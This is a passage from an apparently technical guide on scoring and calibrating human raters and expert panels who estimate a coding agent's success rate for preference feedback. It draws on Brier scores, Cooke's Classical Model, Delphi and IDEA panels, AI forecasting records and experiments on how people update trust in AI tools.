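Two of these raters have the same score of 0.24 but need different help. The one who said 60% to everything knows the agent's average success rate but can't tell which tasks it is more likely to complete. The one who said 100% and 60% sorts the tasks as well as anyone in the table, but both estimates are 20 points too high.

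Forty single runs are enough to show that the rater's estimate of 90% is too high, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would complete 24 or fewer of 40 tasks less than once in a million attempts. But 24 completions are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 74%, so the estimate could be between about 16 and 45 points too high. The range of possible true rates includes the 70% break-even point, so these results can't show that choosing the rewrite was a mistake.

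Telling raters apart is harder still. A rater who answered 70% for every task would score 0.25, and the difference between that and a score of 0.24 has a margin of error of about 0.03. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because they would all be scored against the same 40 results. More tasks would help, and so would more runs per task, because developers could then compare each estimate with a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

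Some specialists object to judging people by the Brier score. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) describes two hypothetical forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The badly calibrated forecaster gets a much better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17 on the scale used here. Nane and Cooke conclude that such scores are generally unfit for evaluating experts.

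For choosing between a rewrite and a patch, though, the Brier score ranks these two forecasters correctly. Suppose the forecasts were about rewrites, and developers chose the rewrite whenever the forecast was above 70%. With the values from the earlier example, they would gain 4,900 over 1,000 bugs using the calibrated forecaster and 5,740 using the badly calibrated one. If they noticed the pattern in the badly calibrated forecaster's forecasts and read every one above 50% as 99%, they would gain 6,900. Developers can use arithmetic to correct a rater's poor calibration afterwards, but not a lack of discrimination.

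### Scoring ranges with Cooke's Classical Model

Risk analysts usually ask each expert for a range. Their best-known method for scoring and combining these ranges is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed for questions such as how far a radioactive plume would spread. For each quantity, experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which are the figures they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

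For raters, a suitable question would be "What percentage of these 200 rewrites will version 12 finish?", not whether a single run will succeed. Hanea and Nane note that Cooke also proposed a version for events that either happen or don't, but analysts have rarely used it and it needs many more seed questions. They also warn that people who expect an extreme result sometimes give 0% or 100% as an outer percentile, so the true value can't fall beyond it. Using groups of tasks with success rates well away from 0% and 100% avoids this problem.

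#### The calibration score

The three figures divide the scale into four bins. If a rater's percentiles are right, 5% of true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. For 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose the true values actually fall 4, 7, 6 and 3. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as

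2 × sum of observed × ln(observed / expected)

which here is

2 × [4 ln(4/1) + 7 ln(7/9) + 6 ln(6/9) + 3 ln(3/1)] = 9.3

The calibration score is the chance of getting a mismatch at least this large if the rater's percentiles were right. Cooke calculates it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for differences between observed and expected counts. A mismatch of 9.3 gives a score of 0.026. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means the percentiles are very unlikely to be right.

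The bins show that seven of the 20 values fell outside the rater's 90% ranges. Only two should have, so the ranges were too narrow. Developers looking for belief errors need to check the bins as well as the score, because the score doesn't show whether a rater leans towards optimism or pessimism. Another rater with 3, 6, 7 and 4 values in the bins would also score 0.026, although that rater's ranges were more often too low than too high.

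#### The information score and the weights

Raters could protect their calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the Classical Model also scores how concentrated their answers are. For one question, the information score is

sum of f × ln(f / r)

where f is the probability of a bin (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05) and r is the share of the whole scale that the bin covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rater who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. The width of the range isn't everything. Someone who answers 15, 17 and 75 also gets 1.15, because 45% of the probability sits in the two points between 15 and 17. The rater's overall information score is the average over all the questions.

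A rater's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose one rater scores 0.026 for calibration and 1.15 for information, and a second scores 0.50 and 0.55. The products are 0.03 and 0.275, so the second rater gets about 90% of the total weight despite giving wider ranges. With a cut-off of 0.05, the second rater would get all the weight. Analysts usually choose the cut-off by trying each expert's calibration score in turn and keeping the one that gives the best combined forecast on the seed questions.

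The weights apply to whole probability distributions. Averaging the raters' percentiles instead is common but can give misleading results. If one rater's 90% range for the agent's success rate is 20% to 30% and another's is 70% to 80%, averaging the end points gives 45% to 55%, a range both raters consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

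### Do the weights help on new questions?

The weights will look good on the seed questions that produced them. Analysts can rarely check them on the real questions, whose answers usually stay unknown, so they set aside some of the seed questions for testing. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 panels that had met between 2006 and 2015. They calculated weights from 80% of each panel's seed questions, used them to combine the experts' forecasts for the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. They scored each combined forecast by multiplying calibration by information, and compared the weighted forecasts with an equal-weight average.

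Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 panels in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weighting won these comparisons because its ranges were narrower and therefore much more informative. Its calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the questions set aside for testing, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A volcano observatory may care a great deal about narrow ranges, but the number of wins overstates the benefit for a developer who only wants an unbiased estimate of the agent's success rate.

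Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. When they averaged the experts' middle figures, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as with equally weighted ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them into distributions. The error with equal weighting was only about 13% larger than with performance weighting, even though Cooke and colleagues had fitted the performance weights to the same questions.

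#### Skill or luck

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are better than others. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If experts differed only by luck, two or three of the 49 real panels would have a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that about a fifth of the panels may contain no real differences between experts, in which case the weights would reflect only luck.

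Raters' errors can still depend far more on the question than on the rater. Nane and Cooke analyzed a 2018 panel of 20 experts who answered 16 seed questions about ice sheets, and recorded where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On some questions, nearly the whole panel erred in the same direction. Weighting only changes how much each person's answer counts, so it can't correct an error they all share.

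#### Clemen's objections

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them. In each of 14 panels, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine panels, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five.

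Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who predict coin tosses, one giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. But if one tail is missing from the record, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Clemen's procedure leaves out each toss in turn, and each time the weights shift towards the expert who gave that toss's result the lower chance.

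Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, tried a different split. For 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, he calculated weights from half of the questions and predicted the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, which assumes that the two comparisons from each panel are independent. The explanation of the tilt is convincing, and together with the later results it makes Clemen's nine out of 14 weak evidence against the method.

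Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to answer each question honestly. They don't, because the calibration score judges a set of answers as a whole, and honest answers earn the best score only over a long run of questions. A rater who wanted a high weight could give ranges covering almost the entire scale on 18 of 20 seeds and absurd ranges on the other two, so that about the right number of true values fell outside. Cooke told Nane and Hanea (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, that gaming is possible in theory but easy to spot, and that in all his applications he had suspected only one expert of letting business interests affect the answers. Raters who work for pay and never meet the developers may be more tempted to game the score, so developers should look through the ranges before trusting the scores.

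#### Too few seeds, or the wrong ones

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. With ten, even an ideal expert can't get a calibration score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require fractions of a question to fall in some bins. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one got four middle figures exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the bin below. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 and treat only large differences in score as meaningful.

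In the ice sheet panel, the experts' weights depended heavily on which seed questions were used. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 of the panel's 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Colson and Cooke's tests support performance weighting as a general method, but they don't show that any one panel's weights are reliable.

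Perhaps the most common complaint is that seed questions differ from the real ones. Cooke's standard answer, which he repeated to Nane and Hanea, is to ask whether anyone would trust two experts equally on the real questions if one had been accurate on the seeds and the other wildly overconfident. Most people wouldn't, but this intuition doesn't show how far skill on the seeds carries over to the real questions. All the tests above used some seed questions to predict performance on others from the same set. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. They cite a couple of studies in which people who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

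AI developers can score raters on rewrites of web applications and again on database migrations to see whether the same people do well on both. If not, the developers need separate seeds for each kind of work.

Cooke developed the method and co-wrote most of these tests, so evidence from other groups is valuable. Hemming and colleagues applied performance weights to 58 people's answers to 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that the weights can improve combined judgments but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They also reported that age, experience and reputation among peers rarely identify the best individuals, so raters' CVs are unlikely to be a good substitute for a seed test.

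### What to do with the scores

Developers can use seed scores in four ways.

| Use | Most suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the rater | Raters whose estimates are all too high or all too low | Uses up the seed questions |
| Extra training | Raters who can't tell tasks the agent passes from tasks it fails | With few seeds, some raters will be there through bad luck |
| Weighting or exclusion | Pools in which a few raters are clearly better than the rest | Can't correct a shared error, and may remove people whose values should count |
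| Statistical recalibration | Raters who sort tasks well but give the wrong numbers | Corrects the estimates and leaves the preference comparisons as they were |

Feedback and training are meant to change what raters believe, and experiments on training can test whether they do. Developers can also use weighting and recalibration, which change how they use raters' beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves.

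#### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the success rate that usually goes with it. A simple version works on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the agent finishes 60% of the tasks to which a rater gives 90%, the stated odds are 9 and the true odds 1.5, so the developers divide this rater's odds by six. A stated 95% then becomes 76%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so they have to cap it at something like 99%. With more data they can fit two numbers, a and b, in

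ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(stated odds)

where a shifts all the estimates up or down and b spreads them out or pulls them together.

Adjusting raters' answers can fix an error that every rater shares, which weighting can't do. The Classical Model never adjusts anyone's answers, and Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers kept assuming that the model did. But 40 seed questions are too few to fit a reliable correction for each rater, so developers may do better to estimate one for the whole pool and test it on fresh questions. The correction also goes out of date once raters learn. If the rater who used to say 90% gets feedback and starts correctly saying 60%, dividing the odds by six would lower that answer to 20%.

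The greater limitation is that training uses comparisons the rater has already made. Changing 90% to 60% in the developers' records does not change the rater's choice of the rewrite over the patch. To benefit from the correction, the developers must either show the rater the corrected figure and ask for the comparison again, or use a learning method that takes beliefs as an input.

The Classical Model uses scores on seed questions to weight and combine estimates of a quantity that has a true value. Developers could also give less weight to preference comparisons from raters who score poorly on these questions, but none of the panels tested anything similar.

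#### Exclusion and values

Forecasting researchers have had success with strict selection, and *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) advises managers to find small groups of skilled forecasters and rely on them. The same policy would remove many raters. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' 49 panels had calibration scores below 0.05, even though they were answering questions from their own fields. Such experts can still be useful when their forecasts are combined. In 74 panels that Hanea and Nane reviewed, fewer than 7% of the combined forecasts scored below 0.05.

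Excluding people is also riskier with raters than with forecasters, because developers want raters' values as well as their beliefs. Suppose a pool has 50 people who use AI at work and 50 who don't, and 10 of the users and 30 of the non-users fail the seed test. Excluding those who failed cuts the non-users' share of the pool from a half to a third. If non-users care more about code that a newcomer can read, that preference will have less influence on the feedback because many non-users misjudged the agent's success rate.

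Hanea and Nane argue that some experts can be given no weight because the remaining experts have usually supplied the same knowledge already. That is reasonable for a success rate, which has one right answer that anybody might know. It doesn't work for values, because one person's wish for readable code doesn't represent the different wishes of the people given no weight.

Developers can avoid much of this loss by excluding a rater from some comparisons rather than all of them. A rater who badly overestimates the agent can still compare finished patches, where beliefs about capability hardly matter, while other raters compare the openings of rewrites.

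## Group procedures for capabilities that cannot yet be tested

When developers plan to train the coding agent on one large batch of comparisons, raters need to know how often the agent will succeed after training. Developers can't measure this by running the agent, because the trained version doesn't exist yet. A small group of experts can estimate it instead, and the developers can include the estimate in the raters' briefing. The evidence in this section comes from panels of specialists and public forecasts of AI progress. Nobody seems to have tested how a panel's estimate affects raters' feedback.

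### Three ways to run a panel

The three procedures below all start with private estimates, so that nobody simply follows the most senior or most talkative person. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports that the usual advice is to use four to ten experts. With fewer than five, one extreme answer can distort the average, and beyond twelve, each extra person adds very little. The paper also recommends choosing people with varied backgrounds.

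The Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Each expert reads the same evidence and sends in an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, including the arguments for unusually high or low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the facilitator then combines them, usually by averaging. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

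In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, experts make private estimates and then meet. A facilitator leads a discussion, and the group tries to agree on a single probability distribution for the unknown quantity. If the group can't agree, later versions of the method use an average. Because the final answer is the group's, it doesn't show whether any one member's estimate improved.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts study the question and answer it privately, discuss each other's answers with a facilitator, and then answer again in private. The organisers average the second answers, weighting them either equally or by each expert's performance on seed questions. The discussion is meant to share evidence and expose misreadings, and the experts do not have to agree.

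### Does discussion improve the estimate?

The evidence that discussion improves experts' estimates is thin but mostly positive. Hanea and colleagues cite experiments in which discussion sometimes improved individual estimates and usually improved the group's. In one small SHELF study, the distribution that three experts agreed on was better than any of their first estimates. Data from IDEA panels suggest that experts keep their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them. But Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which of the established procedures is best.

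The danger is herding, in which experts move towards each other without learning anything new. That makes their errors more alike, so averaging removes less of them. If each of n experts is typically wrong by σ points, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If five experts are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by 4.5 points. Suppose discussion cuts each expert's typical error to 7 points but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. Their average is then typically wrong by 5.4 points, which is worse than before, even though each expert has become more accurate. If the correlation was already 0.5 before they met, the same discussion reduces the average's typical error from 7.7 points to 5.4. Colleagues who have read the same papers and watched the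 same demonstrations probably have correlated errors already, so discussion is more likely to improve their average.

### What panels on AI have found

The OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. Some of its studies asked about a system that a team could build with existing techniques in a year for $1 million, so the experts had no actual system to test. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the project settled on a modified Delphi method, in which a core group of 10 to 15 experts filled in a survey and then met online for three hours.

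The experts liked the meetings, and many said there that they would now answer the survey differently, but none changed their answers when the project offered them the chance. Their ratings never reached a numerical consensus, even on number questions where the discussion showed that they broadly agreed about what AI could do. This was partly because some experts judged whether a system could answer those particular items, while others took the items as samples of a broader ability. A larger panel was no easier to organise, since the project approached 189 people about one survey and 33 completed it. The OECD has since turned towards direct measures, such as benchmark results.

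In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prevented missing revisions by setting aside time for them within the meeting. In a two-hour IDEA workshop, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The baseline probability without a model was 25%. The experts made an estimate for each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, assuming that the task was the hardest the model could solve. They worked in two separate groups and had five minutes to discuss each task.

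On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, close to everyone else's, apparently because a misreading was corrected. On the hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group finished at 70% to 75%, while both experts in the other finished at 38%. Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to the argument each group settled on. One group thought the tasks resembled real malware work, and the other thought solving isolated puzzles was weak evidence of being able to do a messy job.

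However, the discussion may not have caused this difference. The groups' averages were 28% and 27% at the end of the first task, but their private first estimates for the second task were already 16 points apart. People with different views may have ended up in different groups by chance. Whatever the cause, a developer who had hired only one group would have seen close agreement and no sign of the other view. Hanea and colleagues note that when experts split into schools of thought, it can be better to report each school's estimate than to pool them. Pooling here would give an average of 58%, which none of the five believed.

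Murray, Quarks and colleagues ran a larger IDEA study, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They approached 43 experts, recruited nine, and asked each for about 50 estimates, a task that takes weeks or months. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average have some reason to give wide ranges, since the others may know something they don't. Only some of the experts did so, and the correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

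Panels can be very large when their members don't have to meet. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) by 2030 at 21.5% if current practices continue. The margin of error, about 17% to 26%, covers only the uncertainty in the panel's average. It doesn't account for an error that all 272 experts could share, and nobody can check the forecast until 2030.

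### How well people forecast AI progress

Nobody can yet score those panels against outcomes. Benchmark forecasts can be scored, but they come from surveys in which people answer alone. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

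| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no progress would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 if it started from the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. But even a 10-point error in the coding agent's success rate changes the value of a rewrite by 2, which is half the value of the patch.

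These errors go in both directions, so there is no simple correction for them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that its own scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, but the best score at that time was 74.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests for 2021 and 2023 in which forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and AI experts underestimated it even more.

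A 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

All these forecasts concern the best model from any company. Developers may do better at forecasting their own agent, because they know what it will train on and how much earlier rounds helped, but there seem to be no published records of such forecasts.

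AI models can also serve as an inexpensive panel of experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave five simulated experts the scores of several AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked them to estimate the success rate of an agent whose score was missing. When two leading models simulated the experts, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Using the average of the other agents' scores would have given an error of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which agents were being scored, since the estimates were little better than noise when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names.

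The experts gave only one round of estimates, so the study doesn't test whether Delphi's feedback helps. Their ranges were often too narrow, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. On one benchmark, the largest misses came when the missing agent was better than every agent in the evidence. Developers forecasting the result of training face the same difficulty, because they expect the new version to beat all its predecessors.

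### Five estimates for the coding agent

Suppose version 12 of the coding agent finishes 60% of rewrites, and the developers convene an IDEA panel on version 13. They ask, "If we train version 13 to attempt rewrites like these, what percentage of 200 rewrites will it finish, passing all the hidden tests, with one two-hour run for each?" The question includes the training condition because an agent trained to favour patches might stay near 60%. Each panel member receives the success rates of earlier versions, a sample of failed runs and a description of the planned training.

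Each expert gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure, a best guess, and the chance that the true figure lies between the lowest and highest. The forecaster on the panel gives a range of 64% to 80%, a best guess of 72%, and a 60% chance that the range contains the true figure. To compare the experts, the developers scale every range in proportion to represent 90% confidence. For the forecaster, this multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 1.5, which widens the range to 60% to 84%.

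| Expert | First best guess | Revised best guess | Revised 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | 85% | 78% | 68–88% |
| Evaluation engineer | 68% | 68% | 58–78% |
| Reviewer of failed runs | 64% | 66% | 56–76% |
| Forecaster | 72% | 72% | 60–84% |
| Outside researcher | 97% | 70% | 56–84% |
| Panel | 77% | 71% | 58–84% |

In the discussion, the group learns that the outside researcher had allowed the agent three tries. A 70% chance on each try gives a 97% chance of at least one success, so the two answers express the same belief. The reviewer points out that most failed rewrites ran out of time, which the new training does little to fix, and the training engineer lowers their estimate by 7 points. In a Delphi study, the facilitator would have caught the misreading only if the researcher had mentioned the three tries in writing.

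The panel's range comes from averaging the five revised distributions, treated here as bell curves. The averaged distribution gives about a 53% chance that the success rate is above the 70% break-even point. At 71%, a rewrite is worth 4.2 and the patch 4. The rewrite would be worth only 1.6 at 58% and 6.8 at 84%. If the developers had used the first average of 77%, the rewrite would have seemed clearly better than the patch, at 5.4.

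### What to tell the raters

There seems to be no research on how raters use a range like 58% to 84%, so this advice rests on arithmetic. The average value of a rewrite rises linearly with its chance of success. For a rater who cares about average results, an uncertain rate centred on 71% is therefore worth the same as a known rate of 71%. The range shows how easily the choice could turn out wrong, but it doesn't change which option is better for that rater.

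A range without a central figure could do harm. Optimistic raters might settle near 84% and pessimistic ones near 58%, which would bring back the differences in belief that the briefing was supposed to remove. A central figure without a range has a different fault, because raters may take a forecast for a measurement. A reasonable briefing would give both:

> Version 12 finishes about 60% of rewrites like these. Five specialists expect version 13 to finish about 71%, but anything from 58% to 84% is plausible. Please use 71% when you compare. If the two options then seem equally good, mark them as equal.

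The briefing shouldn't tell raters which option to pick, because the break-even point depends on what they value. For a rater who values a finished rewrite at 20 instead of 10, the break-even point falls to 47%. The whole forecast range is above 47%, so this rater can choose the rewrite wherever in that range the true probability lies.

Developers should also interpret the resulting comparisons with care. If raters follow the briefing exactly and never use the "equal" option, they will all choose the rewrite for a 0.2-point advantage, which will look like a strong preference in the data. One solution is to train on a fifth of the batch first, then run the partly trained agent on the 200 rewrites. This takes 400 hours of agent time and gives a success rate with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which can replace much of the guesswork in the next briefing.

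### When a panel is worth the effort

Hanea and colleagues advise using expert judgment only when data are insufficient and there is little chance of collecting more. By that standard, many projects can test the current checkpoint (the latest saved version of the model) instead. Testing it is enough when training will barely change the success rate before the next round of ratings, or when that rate is far from the break-even point. If the break-even point is 70%, an agent that finishes 20% of database migrations would have to gain 50 percentage points in one round before the choice changed.

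A panel is more useful when developers will train on one large batch and the agent could plausibly cross the break-even point during that training. Even then, it may not be worth the effort. If the developers in the example had skipped the panel and told raters the current 60%, the raters would have chosen the patch. By the panel's estimate, that choice would have lost an average of only 0.2 points per bug. If the panel had expected 85%, the loss would have been 3 points per bug, as in the earlier example of raters who underestimated the agent. Before convening a panel, developers can calculate this loss for the highest and lowest estimates they would take seriously.

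This panel will soon learn how accurate its estimates were, unlike the experts who forecast catastrophes by 2030. Once version 13 exists, the developers can run it on the 200 rewrites and compare the result with each expert's first and second estimates. After a few rounds, they will know whether discussion improves the panel's estimates and whether those estimates tend to be too high.

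## Choosing the example outputs raters see first

Before raters compare anything, developers can show them examples of the agent's work. A few real rewrites are easier to picture than a success rate or a panel's forecast, but early examples can also bias raters' later estimates towards them. Developers must therefore choose how many runs to show, which ones, and in what order. Most of the evidence in this section comes from people using AI tools. Two experiments asked people to correct a model's mistakes, which is closer to rating, and only the driving-video experiment involved preference comparisons.

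### How many runs a rater needs to see

Suppose version 12 of the coding agent finishes 60% of its rewrites, and each rater watches three random runs. About 22% of raters (0.6³) will see three successes, and about 6% will see three failures. If all the raters watch the same three runs, they could all start with the same wrong impression.

Three runs also do little to change a firm belief. Take a rater with a belief of 90% and a prior strength of 10, equivalent to nine successes in ten imagined runs. After watching m runs with k successes, the rater's belief should be

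(9 + k) / (10 + m)

Three successes would raise it to 92%, and three failures would lower it to 69%. Only the 6% of raters who saw three failures would drop below the 70% break-even point and start choosing the patch.

Longer samples work better. If exactly 60% of the runs succeed, the belief should fall to 75% after ten runs, 70% after 20 and 67.5% after 30. But random samples usually differ from the true rate. If raters each watch their own ten random runs, about one in six will see at least eight successes and should end up at 85% or higher. Another one in six will see four or fewer and should end up at 65% or lower. After 30 random runs each, only 57% of raters would be below 70%, and it would take about 80 runs each for 90% of them to be below it.

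A plain count could shift the rater's belief much faster. If the rater learned that version 12 had finished 120 of 200 rewrites, and gave those runs as much weight as runs they had watched, their belief would fall to (9 + 120) / (10 + 200), or 61%. People may well give a reported count less weight, but even at a tenth of full weight, it would affect their belief as much as 20 runs watched in full.

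### People update at about half speed

The formula gives the belief a rater should hold, while Biswas and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs actually move. Their 240 online participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The experimenters set the assistant to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. On each trial, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

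The experimenters had also estimated each person's prior strength. From this they calculated the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, required after each trial:

change = (result − belief so far) / (prior strength + number of results so far)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the "belief so far" is what a person would believe if they had followed Bayes' rule from the start. For the rater at 90%, a failure on the first run should lower the belief by 0.9/11, or about 8 points. People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The ratio was 0.52 when Biswas and colleagues used only answers that passed their strictest check, and 0.47 under a looser one.

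The table shows what this could mean for the rater, assuming the total change in belief is also half as large as it should be.

| Runs watched | Successes | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief after half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 75% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 12 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 18 | 67.5% | 78.8% |

In the last column, the rater chooses the rewrite every time. The figures for 20 and 30 runs are extrapolations, because nobody in the experiment saw more than ten trials of a task. Even the 82.5% is only an illustration, because Biswas and colleagues subtracted each person's average change within a task before comparing changes. Their ratio therefore describes how differently people reacted to successes and failures, and doesn't directly measure how far anyone's belief moved over ten trials.

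The number of examples worth showing depends heavily on how we extrapolate. If the rater's belief always moves half as far in total as Bayes' rule would move it, it can never fall below 75%, and no number of examples will make this rater choose the patch. If the rater instead takes half the correct step each time, starting from their current belief, they will reach 70% after about 80 runs. After ten runs the two versions give 82.5% and about 81%, which are too close for a ten-trial experiment to settle which version is right.

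Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next, even though grammar, travel and pictures have little in common. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Once the analysis controlled for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no difference to the starting estimate, so people were carrying over their impression of the AI, including any errors in that impression.

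This is a reason to be careful about showing patches before rewrites. If raters came to believe that the agent's patches always work, they would start about 12 to 17 points more optimistic about rewrites than raters who had first watched a job with a 60% success rate. The carry-over could be larger, because patches and rewrites are more alike than grammar and travel. Giving raters separate examples and a separate success rate for each kind of work should help, although Biswas and colleagues didn't test this.

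People were also more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate. But they had unusually clear evidence, because each trial in the experiment was short and the correct answer appeared straight away. Raters watching a two-hour coding run have a harder time working out what happened, so they may learn even more slowly.

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues also suggests that people adjust cautiously. Someone who took the tool's record at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid 45 cents after seeing one error in ten and 25 cents after seeing five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. People's doubts about whether they could write good instructions for the tool may explain part of the gap.

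### Does it matter which runs come first?

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the examples doesn't matter. Six successes and four failures bring the rater's belief to 75% in any order. But psychologists have found that people sometimes give extra weight to the earliest evidence (a primacy effect) and sometimes to the latest (a recency effect). Boredom can also make the order matter. If the rater stops paying attention after four runs, their belief should be 93% if all four were successes and 64% if all four were failures.

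In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested how first impressions of an AI tool affected 110 university students. The students used the tool, which searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients, to decide whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. All the students checked the same rules, but some saw the tool's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first.

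Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first later underestimated its accuracy on the things it did well. Those who saw its strengths first estimated those strengths more accurately but got more of the rules wrong, probably because they relied on the tool too much. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in each result and had no clear effect on estimates of what the tool did badly. When students predicted the tool's output for particular images, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

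Half of the students could also see explanations of the tool's output, including which parts of a video it had used. The explanations made them more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. Developers who add the agent's own commentary to each example could get the same result.

A newer and larger pair of experiments found weaker order effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed people blurred photographs with a box marking where a model had supposedly found a face. Participants confirmed or moved the box, believing that their feedback would help improve the model, although no model existed. In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the box was right in 24. The boxes' accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and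 stayed at 60% for a third.

Afterwards, the three groups gave the model nearly identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness, between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale. Order had a clear effect only on difficult photographs where the model's box was misplaced. On these, people who had seen most of the errors early followed the model slightly less. Their boxes overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

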